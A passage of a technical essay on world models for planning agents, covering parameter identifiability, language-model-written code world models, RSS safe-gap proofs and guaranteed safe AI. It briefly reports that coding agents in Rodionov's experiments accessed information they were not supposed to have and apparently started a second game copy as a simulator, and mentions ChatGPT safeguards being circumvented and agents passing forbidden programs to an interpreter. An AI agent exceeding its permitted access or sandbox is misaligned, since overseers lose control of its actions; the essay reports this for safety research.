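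When the overlap is partial, the fitted value of a depends on which temperatures the logs cover. Suppose the leak is x³ instead of x, with x now in tens of degrees. If the logs evenly cover temperatures from 0 to 1, the smallest correction gives a = 2.6. If they evenly cover 0 to 2, it gives a = 4.4, although the fan's true value is still 2. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) shows that the selected parameter also depends on how one measures the size of the correction, which is the mismatch between the computer model and reality.

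Bayesian statistics doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) explains that the standard method for calibrating simulations can't separate the physical parameters from the model's error without assumptions about the form of that error. The initial assumptions can influence the estimate however much data arrives. In the example of parcels and battery drain, seven trips overturned odds of 99 to 1. Here, every temperature reading is equally probable under "a strong fan and no leak" and "a weaker fan and a leak", so the odds between them never change.

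### Separating the mechanisms

A different rule for choosing the correction doesn't necessarily help. In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) considers models where the network transforms the equation's output instead of adding to it. A network could then multiply −ax by 3/a and fit the motor's logs for any a above zero, and it isn't clear what a "small" correction would mean. Takeishi looks instead for solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the fit, on the idea that the network's task is simple when the physical parameters are right. He tested this in experiments but says it can't be guaranteed for every problem. For the motor with a leak, the simplest added correction is zero, which again selects a = 3.

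*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) shows that simple combinations of physical equations and generative networks also lack a unique solution. As a remedy, it proposes meta-learning, in which a system learns from many related tasks.

An engineer can avoid the choice by measuring the known mechanism separately and fixing its value. If a bench test shows that the fan cools at 2x, the correction has to be −x. *Model Augmentation for thermo-mechanical hysteretic dynamics* (2026) fixes all the numbers in its hand-written model, which predicts how a structure deforms with temperature and is correct until some of the structure's pillars slip. After that, the deformation depends on the history of the load, which the original variables don't record, so the learned part adds new state variables as well as corrections. Like any hard constraint, a fixed number can't adjust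 if it becomes wrong. If dust weakens the fan, the correction absorbs the change and the model attributes it to something other than the fan.

The robot could also switch the fan off and watch the motor cool. Let s be 1 when the fan is on and 0 when it is off, and write the model as

x′ = −a·s·x + g(x)

With the fan off, x′ is −x, so g must be −x. With the fan on, x′ is −3x, so a must be 2. The answer is unique, so there is no need to ask for the smallest correction. Comparing the two settings works for the same reason that a week with a lower speed limit would show whether slow robots cause congestion.

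The experiment still relies on hand-written structure, because the formula doesn't let g depend on s. If it did, the correction could be −x with the fan off and anything with the fan on, and every value of a would fit again. The programmer has left out the arrow from the fan to the leak, which is correct if heat escapes through the casing at the same rate whether or not the fan is running. If the fan also blows air across the casing, omitting the arrow is wrong, and the value of a will again include some of the heat lost through the casing.

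## Can a language model write the world model in the programmer's place?

In the example of the robot's motor, a programmer wrote the cooling equation and decided that the fan doesn't affect the leak, and learning supplied the missing numbers. Language models can now do part of the programmer's work. They write the transition function as an ordinary program, called a *code world model*, which a conventional planner runs to predict the results of possible actions. A person can read, test and change the lines of this program, whereas a neural world model like MuZero's consists of millions of learned numbers.

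### Write, test, repair

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, is an early system of this kind. According to Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, it builds a Python model of its environment from interaction, revises the model when it is inconsistent with the recorded transitions, and plans with it. For the warehouse robot, such a loop could run as follows:

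1. The language model receives a list of the state's variables and the robot's actions, with some recorded transitions and any rules that people have written down. It writes a function that computes the next state.
2. A test program runs the function on every recorded transition and compares the output with what happened.
3. If they differ, the language model receives the failed cases and rewrites the function.
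4. Once the function reproduces the record, a planner uses it to search for the best action.
5. The robot performs that action, and the new transition joins the record. If the function predicted it wrongly, the loop goes back to step 3.

A first attempt might look like this:

```python
def next_state(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if state["stopped"]:
        return new
    if action == "east":
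        new["cell"] += 1
        new["battery"] -= 1
    return new
```

Suppose the record shows that the robot drove east from cell 12 with a parcel, and its battery fell from 7 to 5. The function predicts 6, so it fails the test. The language model could repair it with "use two units when carrying a parcel" or with "use two units in cell 12". Both versions fit the record, but they predict different battery levels after a loaded trip from cell 30. The language model will probably write the version about parcels, because its training text contains a great deal about heavy loads and very little about cell 12. A neural network that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge and needs more trips to learn the same rule.

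### Many small laws with weights

The loop works best when each action has one definite result. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, no deterministic function can reproduce the whole record.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, present a system called OneLife for such environments. A language model writes many small laws instead of one large function. Each law has a condition that determines when it applies, and it gives probabilities for the next values of a few variables. Each law also has a weight, *w*, that learning adjusts. Where several laws apply to the same variable, the weights act as exponents:

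P(value) ∝ law₁(value)<sup>w₁</sup> × law₂(value)<sup>w₂</sup> × …

Suppose one law gives the warehouse robot a 90% chance of advancing when it drives east, and another, which applies only on a wet floor, gives it a 25% chance. On a dry floor only the general law applies, so the prediction is 90%. On a wet floor both apply, and with weights of 1 the odds of advancing are (0.9 × 0.25) to (0.1 × 0.75), or 3 to 1, which is 75%. If robots in the record advance only half the time on wet floors, raising the wet-floor law's weight to 2 brings the odds to 1 to 1 and leaves the dry-floor prediction at 90%.

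OneLife adjusts only the laws that affected the variable in question, so a skid on a wet floor doesn't change the battery law. This makes it easier to tell which law caused an error.

Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on a version of Crafter, a survival game with crafting, combat and zombies that move partly at random. OneLife inferred the game's laws from a single episode in which the agent explored without a goal or reward. The researchers then tested how highly the resulting model ranked the true next state among false ones, and it did better than PoE-World, an earlier system that also combines many small programs, in 16 of 23 scenarios. They also simulated different strategies inside the model and correctly identified the better ones.

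### Planning with an exact program

A correct deterministic program makes no prediction errors, so it is most useful in long plans, where a predictor's small errors at each step add up.

Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured the difference in three small simulated worlds. They gave a language model the rules of each world in plain language. When it turned the rules into a program, the program reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. When the same language model predicted each next state directly from the rules, it made at least one error in every run.

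To test planning, they then used one of these worlds, which simulates a software team that can ship features, fix bugs or reduce its technical debt (shortcuts in its code that cause bugs later). An episode lasts 12 steps, and the score is the number of features shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the debt.

| How the agent chose its actions | Steps it looked ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the program | 3 | 7.5 |
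| Planning with the true environment | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule, no model | – | 5.0 |
| Random actions | – | 3.8 |
| Planning with the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 |

The tie at 7.5 is expected if the program matches the environment exactly. The 0.0 is harder to interpret. Asking the language model for every prediction took 86 seconds per episode, so that planner looked two steps ahead instead of three. When the software couldn't read a reply, it also assumed that nothing would change. Schwoebel and colleagues didn't record how often this happened, so some of the failure may have come from badly formatted replies rather than wrong predictions.

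A "verified" program can still be wrong. Their software accepts a program if it has the right inputs and outputs and runs on a set of test cases without breaking conditions the programmer has declared, such as that no count may be negative. A second language model can also compare the code with the rules. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, every one passed, but none was correct in all cases.

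The worlds are tiny, and several of the researchers work for Quome, which hosts the software they tested. In a separate test with artificial rules, the programs' average accuracy fell from 100% in worlds with 4 interacting rules to 53% with 8, 25% with 12 and 15% with 16. The language model had 7 billion parameters and ran on a laptop. Larger models may stay accurate with more rules, but a real warehouse has far more than 16.

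Much of the program's accuracy came from the written rules. When the language model was given 1,000 recorded transitions and no rules, its program gave the right answer in 43% of test cases, compared with 100% when it had the rules. Without the rules, two larger language models scored 43% and 33%. The recorded transitions came from random actions, which seldom built up enough debt to show how debt causes bugs, so a better programmer would have had the same difficulty.

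Choosing the actions deliberately helped more than using a larger model. Schwoebel and colleagues listed 108 candidate versions of the rules and eliminated each one when it contradicted an observation. An agent that picked the actions that the remaining candidates disagreed about most found the true rules after 11.2 steps on average. With random actions, it took 14.7 steps and failed to identify two of the five sets of rules.

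### Choosing the form before fitting the numbers

In physical tasks, a program can also contain the wrong kind of equation. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) separates the choice of equation from the choice of its numbers. The method starts with a short list of possible forms for each task. For a task in which a simulated agent pushes a block, three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the block keeps sliding once contact ends, give eight possible forms. The method runs short experiments in the simulator to choose one, then fits the numbers in that form to recorded movements. It minimises the error over several steps because the planner will have to look several steps ahead.

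Bai compared the resulting programs with those of six earlier methods, in which a large language model wrote the code freely. Every method used the same recordings and planner, with 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Best earlier code method | VisualPatchWorld | Planning with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 98 | 96 | 100 |
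| Reaching with a jointed arm | 30 | 72 | 100 |
| Pushing a block | 2 | 22 | 96 |
| Moving a cube | 84 | 86 | 94 |
| Average | 45.5 | 69.0 | 97.5 |

The best earlier method varies by task, and the 45.5% is from the one with the best average. VisualPatchWorld beats it by 23.5 points, almost entirely because of the arm, block and cube tasks. In the arm task, two of the earlier programs moved the fingertip directly, as though it were a free point. VisualPatchWorld's program turns the joints and then calculates where the fingertip ends up.

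This is a success for readable programs, but hardly for programs written by language models, because no language model wrote the dynamics in VisualPatchWorld's reported results. Its designers narrowed the options by supplying the list of forms for each task, and the method ran experiments that the other methods did not. These two advantages probably account for much of the 23.5 points.

Block-pushing shows that a program with small prediction errors can still be a poor basis for planning. The fitted program was off by one pixel after one step and ten pixels after eight, yet the planner succeeded in only 22% of attempts. Contact between the agent and the block is rare and decisive, so a small error at that moment can make a good plan look bad. Re-checking the most promising 30% of the plans in the true simulator raised success to 96%. A warehouse robot has no true simulator, so it would have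 to rely on the program or try the plan in the warehouse.

### Passing the test and losing the game

The usual acceptance test checks a program on a sample of transitions. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a small chess-like game to show that a program can pass this test perfectly and still be bad for planning.

Two players try to capture each other's general on a board of 25 squares. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Players who move at random usually lose a general long before that, so the rule decides only 2.5% of their games. But competent players protect their generals, so it decides about half of theirs.

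He then asked a language model to write the game as a program, but left the new rule out of the description. The program had to agree with every transition in about 40 random games. If the rule decides a random game with probability *r*, the chance that none of *N* games reveals it is

P(test misses the rule) = (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, this is 36%. Of 20 programs, 9 passed the test, and the rule had not decided any game in their samples. A planner using one of these programs won 34.5% of its games against an identical planner that had the true rules, counting draws as half a win. Two planners with the true rules each score about 50%. When the language model got the complete rules, all 20 programs passed, and planners using them scored 47.1%.

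The programs that passed may have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín isolated the effect of the missing rule by writing a program by hand that lacked only that rule. A planner using this program won 40.4% of 2,400 games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the true rules. The missing rule therefore lowered the win rate by about 9 percentage points.

The incomplete programs were right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner visited, because the rule matters only at the very end of a game. Measuring accuracy on those positions therefore doesn't make the problem obvious. A program that is wrong only about the last of 100 positions is 99% accurate, even though it makes an error in every game that gets that far. But without the rule, the planner has no reason to keep its pieces for move 100.

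Aguilar Martín proves a limit on the damage that counts games instead of positions:

loss in win rate ≤ P(the planner consults the program at least once where it is wrong)

This is because two planners given the same random numbers, one using the true rules and the other the faulty program, get identical answers until the search reaches a case where the program is wrong. Up to that point they make identical moves, so only games in which the search reaches such a case can end differently. This includes cases in positions that come up only in the search and never in the game itself.

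A larger sample makes the test more likely to reject a faulty program. For this game, a sample of about 180 random games would reduce the chance of overlooking the missing rule to 1%. But rejecting a program is easier than repairing it. When Aguilar Martín gave the language model 54 real examples of the missing rule and up to 12 rounds of correction, it didn't add the rule to the program. When he stated the rule in words, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

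His conclusion that language models translate rules into code but don't infer them from examples is too strong as a general claim. He tried each form of repair only a few times, with models from a single family, and OneLife found many of Crafter's laws from observation alone. A programmer would still be unwise to rely on examples to fill a gap in a written description.

The problem also doesn't arise in every game. For several small games with complete rules, Aguilar Martín found that programs that passed the test were also right, or very nearly right, about the planner's positions. He checked all 5,478 positions that can occur in noughts and crosses and found no error that could affect play. The risk comes from rules that seldom come up in random play but often do in good play.

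The warehouse has rules like that. If someone presses the stop button on one trip in a thousand, a test on 40 ordinary trips has a 96% chance of including no press. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 4,600 trips, so pressing the button during a test is much quicker.

More generally, the tests should include situations that a competent planner seeks out. Aguilar Martín built another game, with hidden information, in which a program passed 2,000 random test games and then lost every game it was used for. When a game played by a trusted planner replaced one of the 2,000, 4 of 8,190 checks failed, which exposed the fault. The program still passed 99.95% of the checks, so the test works only if a single failure is enough to reject a program.

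### Does a capable agent need a permanent model?

The experiments so far assume that the agent should have a program that models its world. Rodionov tested that assumption with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player must find out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses compared with people who are new to the game.

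He used a coding agent, a language model that can write files and run programs, and added one requirement at a time:

- The *textual* version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The *executable* version must also maintain the description as a program, with code for planning.
- The *simplification* version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The *verification* version also has to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. It gets a fixed layout for its program and ready-made tools for finding mismatches.

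Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models, at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Version | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Executable | 33.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| Simplification | 30.6 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| Verification | 39.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

Averaged over the four columns, requiring a program lowered the score by 1.8 points, simplification raised it by 4.0, and verification raised it by another 4.5. Moving from the weakest language model setting to the strongest raised the average score by 38 points. The agent with verification scored highest in every column, but by Rodionov's measure it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the textual version.

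These differences are uncertain because each agent played each game only once. In one game, the verification version scored 4.8 at the strongest setting, while the textual version scored 90.6. The last step also introduced several changes at once, so the gain may come from the fixed layout or the tools rather than the exact replay.

Rodionov later repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the textual version completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than people needed and scored 96.0. The verification version scored 98.8 and used more than three times as much computation. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so the model's training data may have included them, although Rodionov hid the games' names.

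The results suggest that a strong language model gains little from having to maintain one complete program that models a small game. They don't show that an agent can do without code, because the textual version could still write and run short programs at any time.

Changes to the *harness*, the software that connects the language model to the game, may also affect the score. Rodionov sped up the program the agent plays through and added a prompt asking an agent that keeps losing to consider what it may have overlooked. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version's score then rose from 74.8 to 82.0. He ran the new version only once and didn't test the two changes separately, so the cause of the rise is uncertain.

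All these scores come from the public games, which the benchmark's designers describe as an easier demonstration set. The designers keep other games private to test whether an agent can cope with games it hasn't seen, and Rodionov's agents haven't played those. The scores measure how well an agent plays, not how accurate its model of the game is.

Besides a high score, a reason to want a program in a warehouse is that an engineer can check it before the robot moves if it's permanent. The engineer can't check a description in the same way if the agent keeps rewriting it as it works.

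### What is left for the programmer

A programmer who uses a code world model spends less time writing functions and more time describing, reviewing and testing them. The description matters most, because leaving a rule out of it has much the same effect as leaving it out of hand-written code. Aguilar Martín's experiments suggest that the usual tests and examples may not make up for the omission.

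A program is easier to review than a neural network. An engineer can search it for every line that mentions the stop button, which is impossible in MuZero's internal state. For longer programs, the engineer can have the language model write several versions independently and check the cases where they disagree. When Schwoebel and colleagues compared 30 programs this way, disagreement with the majority identified every error without a false alarm. The method fails if every version contains the same misreading of an ambiguous rule, just as several networks can all learn the same shortcut.

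The programmer can also constrain what the language model writes by choosing each function's inputs. If the function for the next battery level receives only the present level, the action and the load, its output can't depend on anything else, however the language model writes the function's body. The programmer thereby sets the arrows of the causal graph, which is a hard constraint of the kind Holtman's designs rely on, although a safety proof would need more.

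Agents that write and run code also need limits on what they can access. In earlier experiments, Rodionov found that an agent had accessed information it wasn't supposed to have, and that an agent had apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator. He now runs the agents in isolation, without general internet access.

Choosing the variables is still largely the programmer's job. Khan and colleagues had to rebuild Crafter so that it listed every object and its properties, because the original game didn't provide its state in a form OneLife could use. In the worlds that Schwoebel and colleagues built, people declared the variables, actions and conditions that must always hold. In Bai's arm task, much of the improvement came from describing the arm by its joints instead of its fingertip.

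Perception is also unsolved. Most of these programs start from a list of facts, which somebody has to produce from camera images. Bai wrote separate image-processing software for each task. When the planner used this software's output instead of the simulator's exact state, the average success rate fell from 69% to 61%, and the success rate with the cube fell from 86% to 66%. A large vision-language model could name the objects but couldn't locate them accurately enough for planning.

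If the robot can't see everything, the program also has to work out what might be hidden, which a test on transitions doesn't check. Aguilar Martín had a language model write a version of noughts and crosses in which players can't see the whole board, without telling the model what was hidden. The program correctly predicted how every tested move changed the true board, but its predictions of what a player could see were correct in only 2% of cases.

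## Can a partly hand-written model support a safety proof for a capable agent?

Tests on sampled cases can miss an important case, as happened with the rule missing from Aguilar Martín's chess-like game. A proof can cover every case that a model allows. Engineers already write such proofs for aircraft controllers and robots that must avoid collisions. Some researchers want similar proofs for much more capable AI systems, which act in settings that nobody can describe completely.

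### A safe distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, proposed in 2017. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. *VLM-CASE* (2026) restates the formula for the gap that this requires:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v<sub>L</sub>² / 2b<sub>L</sub>

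Here v is the rear car's speed and v<sub>L</sub> is the front car's. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then it brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b<sub>L</sub>.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s², so it could stop in 25 metres. The safe gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances, about 40.4 metres.

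We can prove that this gap is enough by comparing the worst case with everything else the bounds allow. At every moment, the front car is further ahead than in the worst case if it brakes less sharply, and the car behind is further back if it accelerates less or brakes harder. So the gap is never smaller than in the worst case, where it shrinks steadily and reaches zero just as the car behind stops.

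This proof holds for any front driver whose car can't brake harder than 8 m/s², so it doesn't require predicting what that driver will do.

The proof fails if a bound is wrong. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe gap is 58.8 metres. A car that follows the programmed rule and keeps the 40.4 metres it calculated could hit the car in front at up to 10.5 m/s.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS can't prevent a rear-end collision with a vehicle the perception system hasn't detected. Detection is usually learned, so a hand-written rule with a complete proof still depends on a neural network.

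*VLM-CASE* makes the formula itself depend partly on learning. A vision-language model, which interprets images, assesses the road surface and visibility. The formula adjusts the assumed braking to the surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and shrinks as visibility improves. If the model misclassifies ice as wet asphalt, the assumed braking can be too strong, and the formula will then give too short a gap.

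### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Their design has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the model's builders are unsure about.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
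- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the two-car example, the world model is the equations of motion and their bounds, the specification is that the car behind never hits the one in front, and the verifier's output is the short proof above. The AI system can be a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

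Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this level of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

They rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | What people contribute | What a machine contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data and the program | The training set-up | Whatever it picks up from the data |
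| 1 | A black-box simulator | The training set-up | The whole simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | Known scientific models, to test whether the generator finds them plausible | The generator and its models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, and some or all of the models | Possibly drafts of the models |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws, and the models where feasible | Possibly the models and the proofs |
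| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification | Nothing about the world |

A *sound abstraction* can leave out detail, but it must allow everything the detailed laws allow. Unlike the causal abstractions discussed earlier, it does not have to give the same answers as the detailed model. It can be too pessimistic, as RSS is when it assumes the front car will brake as hard as possible.

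Dalrymple and colleagues consider only some levels sufficient. They require the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and want people to be able to audit it. By that standard, level 0 is too weak, and a black-box simulator is doubtful at best. Whether level 2 meets the standard depends on how much the tests against known models reveal. Levels 3 and 4 meet it if people can complete the audit or the proof, and level 5 avoids the problem by assuming nothing about the world.

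One system can combine levels. For example, engineers might prove that a sensor works in every possible world but use a weaker model for the people around it.

Language models could write much of the world model as code. Dalrymple and colleagues place such programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Starting from physics would be more rigorous but would need an enormous amount of computation. It would also leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells as well as on physical laws.

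The specification can also be partly learned. A programmer might write "never drive towards a person" in formal logic and train a neural network to classify what counts as a person. The proof is then vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate the verifier on a separate scale from 0 to 10, and say that strong guarantees need one of the top three levels. At level 8, the verifier can report how much of the space of possible situations it has not covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no person could follow.

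### How much does the model have to predict?

Critics doubt that anyone could build a readable model good enough to check a powerful AI system, even with extensive help from other AI systems. For example, if the system writes software and the specification forbids security holes, the world model must distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered hole. If it can't, a cautious verifier has to reject all the code. A model that can make this distinction may need to be nearly as intelligent as the system it checks.

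Defenders reply that people don't have to write the whole model, and that it only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification, for the outputs the AI system might produce. It doesn't have to match the system's general ability to predict. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without modelling its users. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing it well.

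The critics answer that existing tools can handle bridges and protocols. For anything more ambitious, they expect the safety-relevant variables to depend on so many other things that predicting them is as hard as predicting the world.

Who is right depends on the specification, especially on whether it involves human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues think a model of people may be impossible to make both readable and highly accurate, since an accurate one would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a *nondeterministic* model of people, as RSS does for the front driver. Such a model lists a range of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them.

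A partly hand-written model can support a safety proof for a warehouse robot. Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s². It stops within 1.5 seconds and 2 metres. If people walk at up to 2 m/s, someone could come 3 metres closer in that time, so the robot is safe if it brakes whenever a person is within 5 metres. The proof doesn't require predicting where anyone will go. But if people might run at 6 m/s, the distance rises to 11 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot would rarely reach full speed.

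A nondeterministic model works much less well for a system that gives advice. Whether the advice does harm depends on what the listener does with it, and almost any sentence could lead somebody to do something harmful. If the proof must hold for every possible reaction, the system can say almost nothing. To allow useful advice, the model has to separate plausible reactions from far-fetched ones, which requires the detailed knowledge of people that nondeterminism was meant to make unnecessary.

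The specification "the robot stops within one second of a press of the stop button" requires no predictions about people, but "the robot never makes people less willing to press the button" requires a model of what they notice and believe. So the defenders' reply is convincing for many physical specifications, but not for a capable system that affects the world mainly through what people decide.

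Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but such a model could be like MuZero's, which nobody can read. The argument doesn't show that an equally accurate, auditable model exists.

### Agents that run programs

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) raises a different objection, which applies to language-model agents that can run code. Such an agent could run one program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. To know whether the agent is safe, we have to know whether the first program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program, so no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will do something dangerous.

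The question can be answered in principle because real computers have limited time and memory. But Franco and Gershenson show that it is PSPACE-complete under those limits, so no known method answers it quickly in every case.

The paper's title is stronger than its result requires. The paper also proves that any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must fail to certify some safe ones. A designer can accept this limit because guaranteed safe AI doesn't need a verdict on every possible agent. It can use only the outputs it can prove safe, although this means rejecting some that are useful and harmless.

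The result matters more for ordinary safeguards, such as a list of approved tools. Such a list offers little protection if it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data. Franco and Gershenson compare this to a chatbot that talks a person into committing a crime.

Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, if a warehouse has two exits and each robot is proven never to block more than one, two robots can still block both. The proof has to cover the whole fleet, or at least include rules for how the robots share the exits.

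### Checking a model while it is still learning

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. Other researchers are looking for ways to keep a proof valid while the agent's model changes.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot that delivers packages. A person or a language model writes a specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", and software turns it into a reward. The robot learns a world model in a form that a verifier can analyse, and the verifier checks the policy repeatedly during learning instead of once at the end.

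Suppose the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the model to include an estimate of its reliability in each area, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

One way to do this is to keep every model that is consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under every one of them. Suppose three models put the probability of a collision in the shortcut at 0, 0.1% and 4% per trip, and the limit is 0.5%. The robot must stay out until new evidence rules out the third model. Ideally, that evidence would come from a camera in the corridor, because the verifier doesn't allow the robot to drive there.

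Unanimous agreement doesn't help if every model has the same gap, for instance because the programmer never included forklifts as a variable.

If something blocks a corridor, Delgrange proposes that a language model revise the specification and write a new world model as a program. A verifier would return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to make corrections. The paper is a research proposal without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges several obstacles. The programs may contradict themselves, verification may be too slow to repeat so often, and errors may grow as the specification or the model drifts. Existing methods that require agreement between models need a lot of data and don't scale to large environments.

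Researchers who specialise in assurance, the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe, need more than accurate predictions. Zou (2026) writes for a group of them at the University of York in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A learned model may capture the fact that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility worsens and everything else stays the same, which is a question about an intervention.

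Zou wants a model's assumptions, uncertainty, causal dependencies and operating limits to be explicit, along with which behaviour is acceptable. Much of this is explicit in a single line of RSS, so anyone who doubts the figure of 8 m/s² can find it and challenge it. In most learned world models, this information is missing or kept outside the model.

Zou also warns that a system's planner, simulator, monitors and written safety case may each treat uncertainty differently. If the simulator uses a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² and the planner uses 5 m/s², a proof about one doesn't carry over to the other. As a remedy, Zou proposes a Structural Causal World Model, intended to support the same reasoning from design through to operation.

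### A readable model without an agent

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, wants to produce a powerful world model that isn't part of an agent. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he proposes a process that compresses a large body of data into the shortest possible description, written in a language people can read, such as Python. People would then study the result as they would a large program or a physics textbook, and use it to work on problems such as AI alignment.

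He expects the shortest description to be readable because it would avoid repetition. It would state what many cells have in common once, in a general concept of a cell, and define larger things in terms of smaller ones. Each definition would be simple given the ones before it. He argues that this is how people understand complicated things, even though they can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Older symbolic systems failed because they also had to *learn* by searching through symbolic descriptions. His process could learn in some other way, as long as its output was symbolic.

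Ruthenis thinks this might take three to five years. He describes the theory for learning abstractions from suitable data as well developed, but he has only preliminary ideas about how to sort raw data into suitable sets.

The proposal drew several objections:

- Byrnes argued that a good world model needs an agent. There is no end to what one could learn about wrinkled shirts, and only something with goals has a reason to study one thing rather than another. Ruthenis replied that people can make this choice by selecting the data.
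- A researcher in program induction, the field that infers programs from examples, said the plan would need a revolution in that field. Its researchers already use neural networks and layered concepts, and he couldn't see what Ruthenis would add. Ruthenis said he would draw on other fields, but kept his detailed reasons private.
- A model of a world with people in it has to model agents, and a very capable simulated agent might try to influence whoever is running the model. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, for instance by modelling only biology. The objector answered that human choices affect almost everything people record.
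- Another critic cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in mind, yet people can find their way around it.

The last reply is good because a model can be long and still have parts that people can understand separately. The objection from program induction is harder to answer without a working algorithm. Even if the plan succeeds, the shortest description of the warehouse's logs could reverse cause and effect between congestion and slow robots. A readable model would make that mistake easier to find, but someone would still have to check the model against the warehouse.

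### From the model to the world

A proof about a model shows that the system meets its specification if the world behaves as the model allows. No proof within the model can show that the world does behave that way, so the evidence for that has to come from the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how much depends on it. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then

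P(the policy is safe in the world) ≥ (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

This formula bounds the chance of breaking the specification, whereas the simulation lemma bounds the error in a predicted score. A warehouse robot that takes one step a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. If its model is wrong once in 100,000 steps, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of a safe shift. A 99% guarantee requires no more than about one error in 2.9 million steps. The true risk may be much lower, because most errors are harmless, but the formula doesn't distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

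Testing can support such a figure, but it takes many trials. If n independent trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the robot's model errs less than once in 2.9 million steps, engineers would need about 8.6 million steps without an error, or 300 full shifts.

The result also applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car's safety record may no longer predict its future safety if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A planner can change the conditions too, since a search through thousands of plans may find one that the verifier accepts only because the model is wrong about it.

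*Conservative bounds* reduce how accurate the model has to be. RSS needs only an upper limit on the front car's braking, so an overestimate does no harm to the proof. But each extra margin makes the system less useful:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
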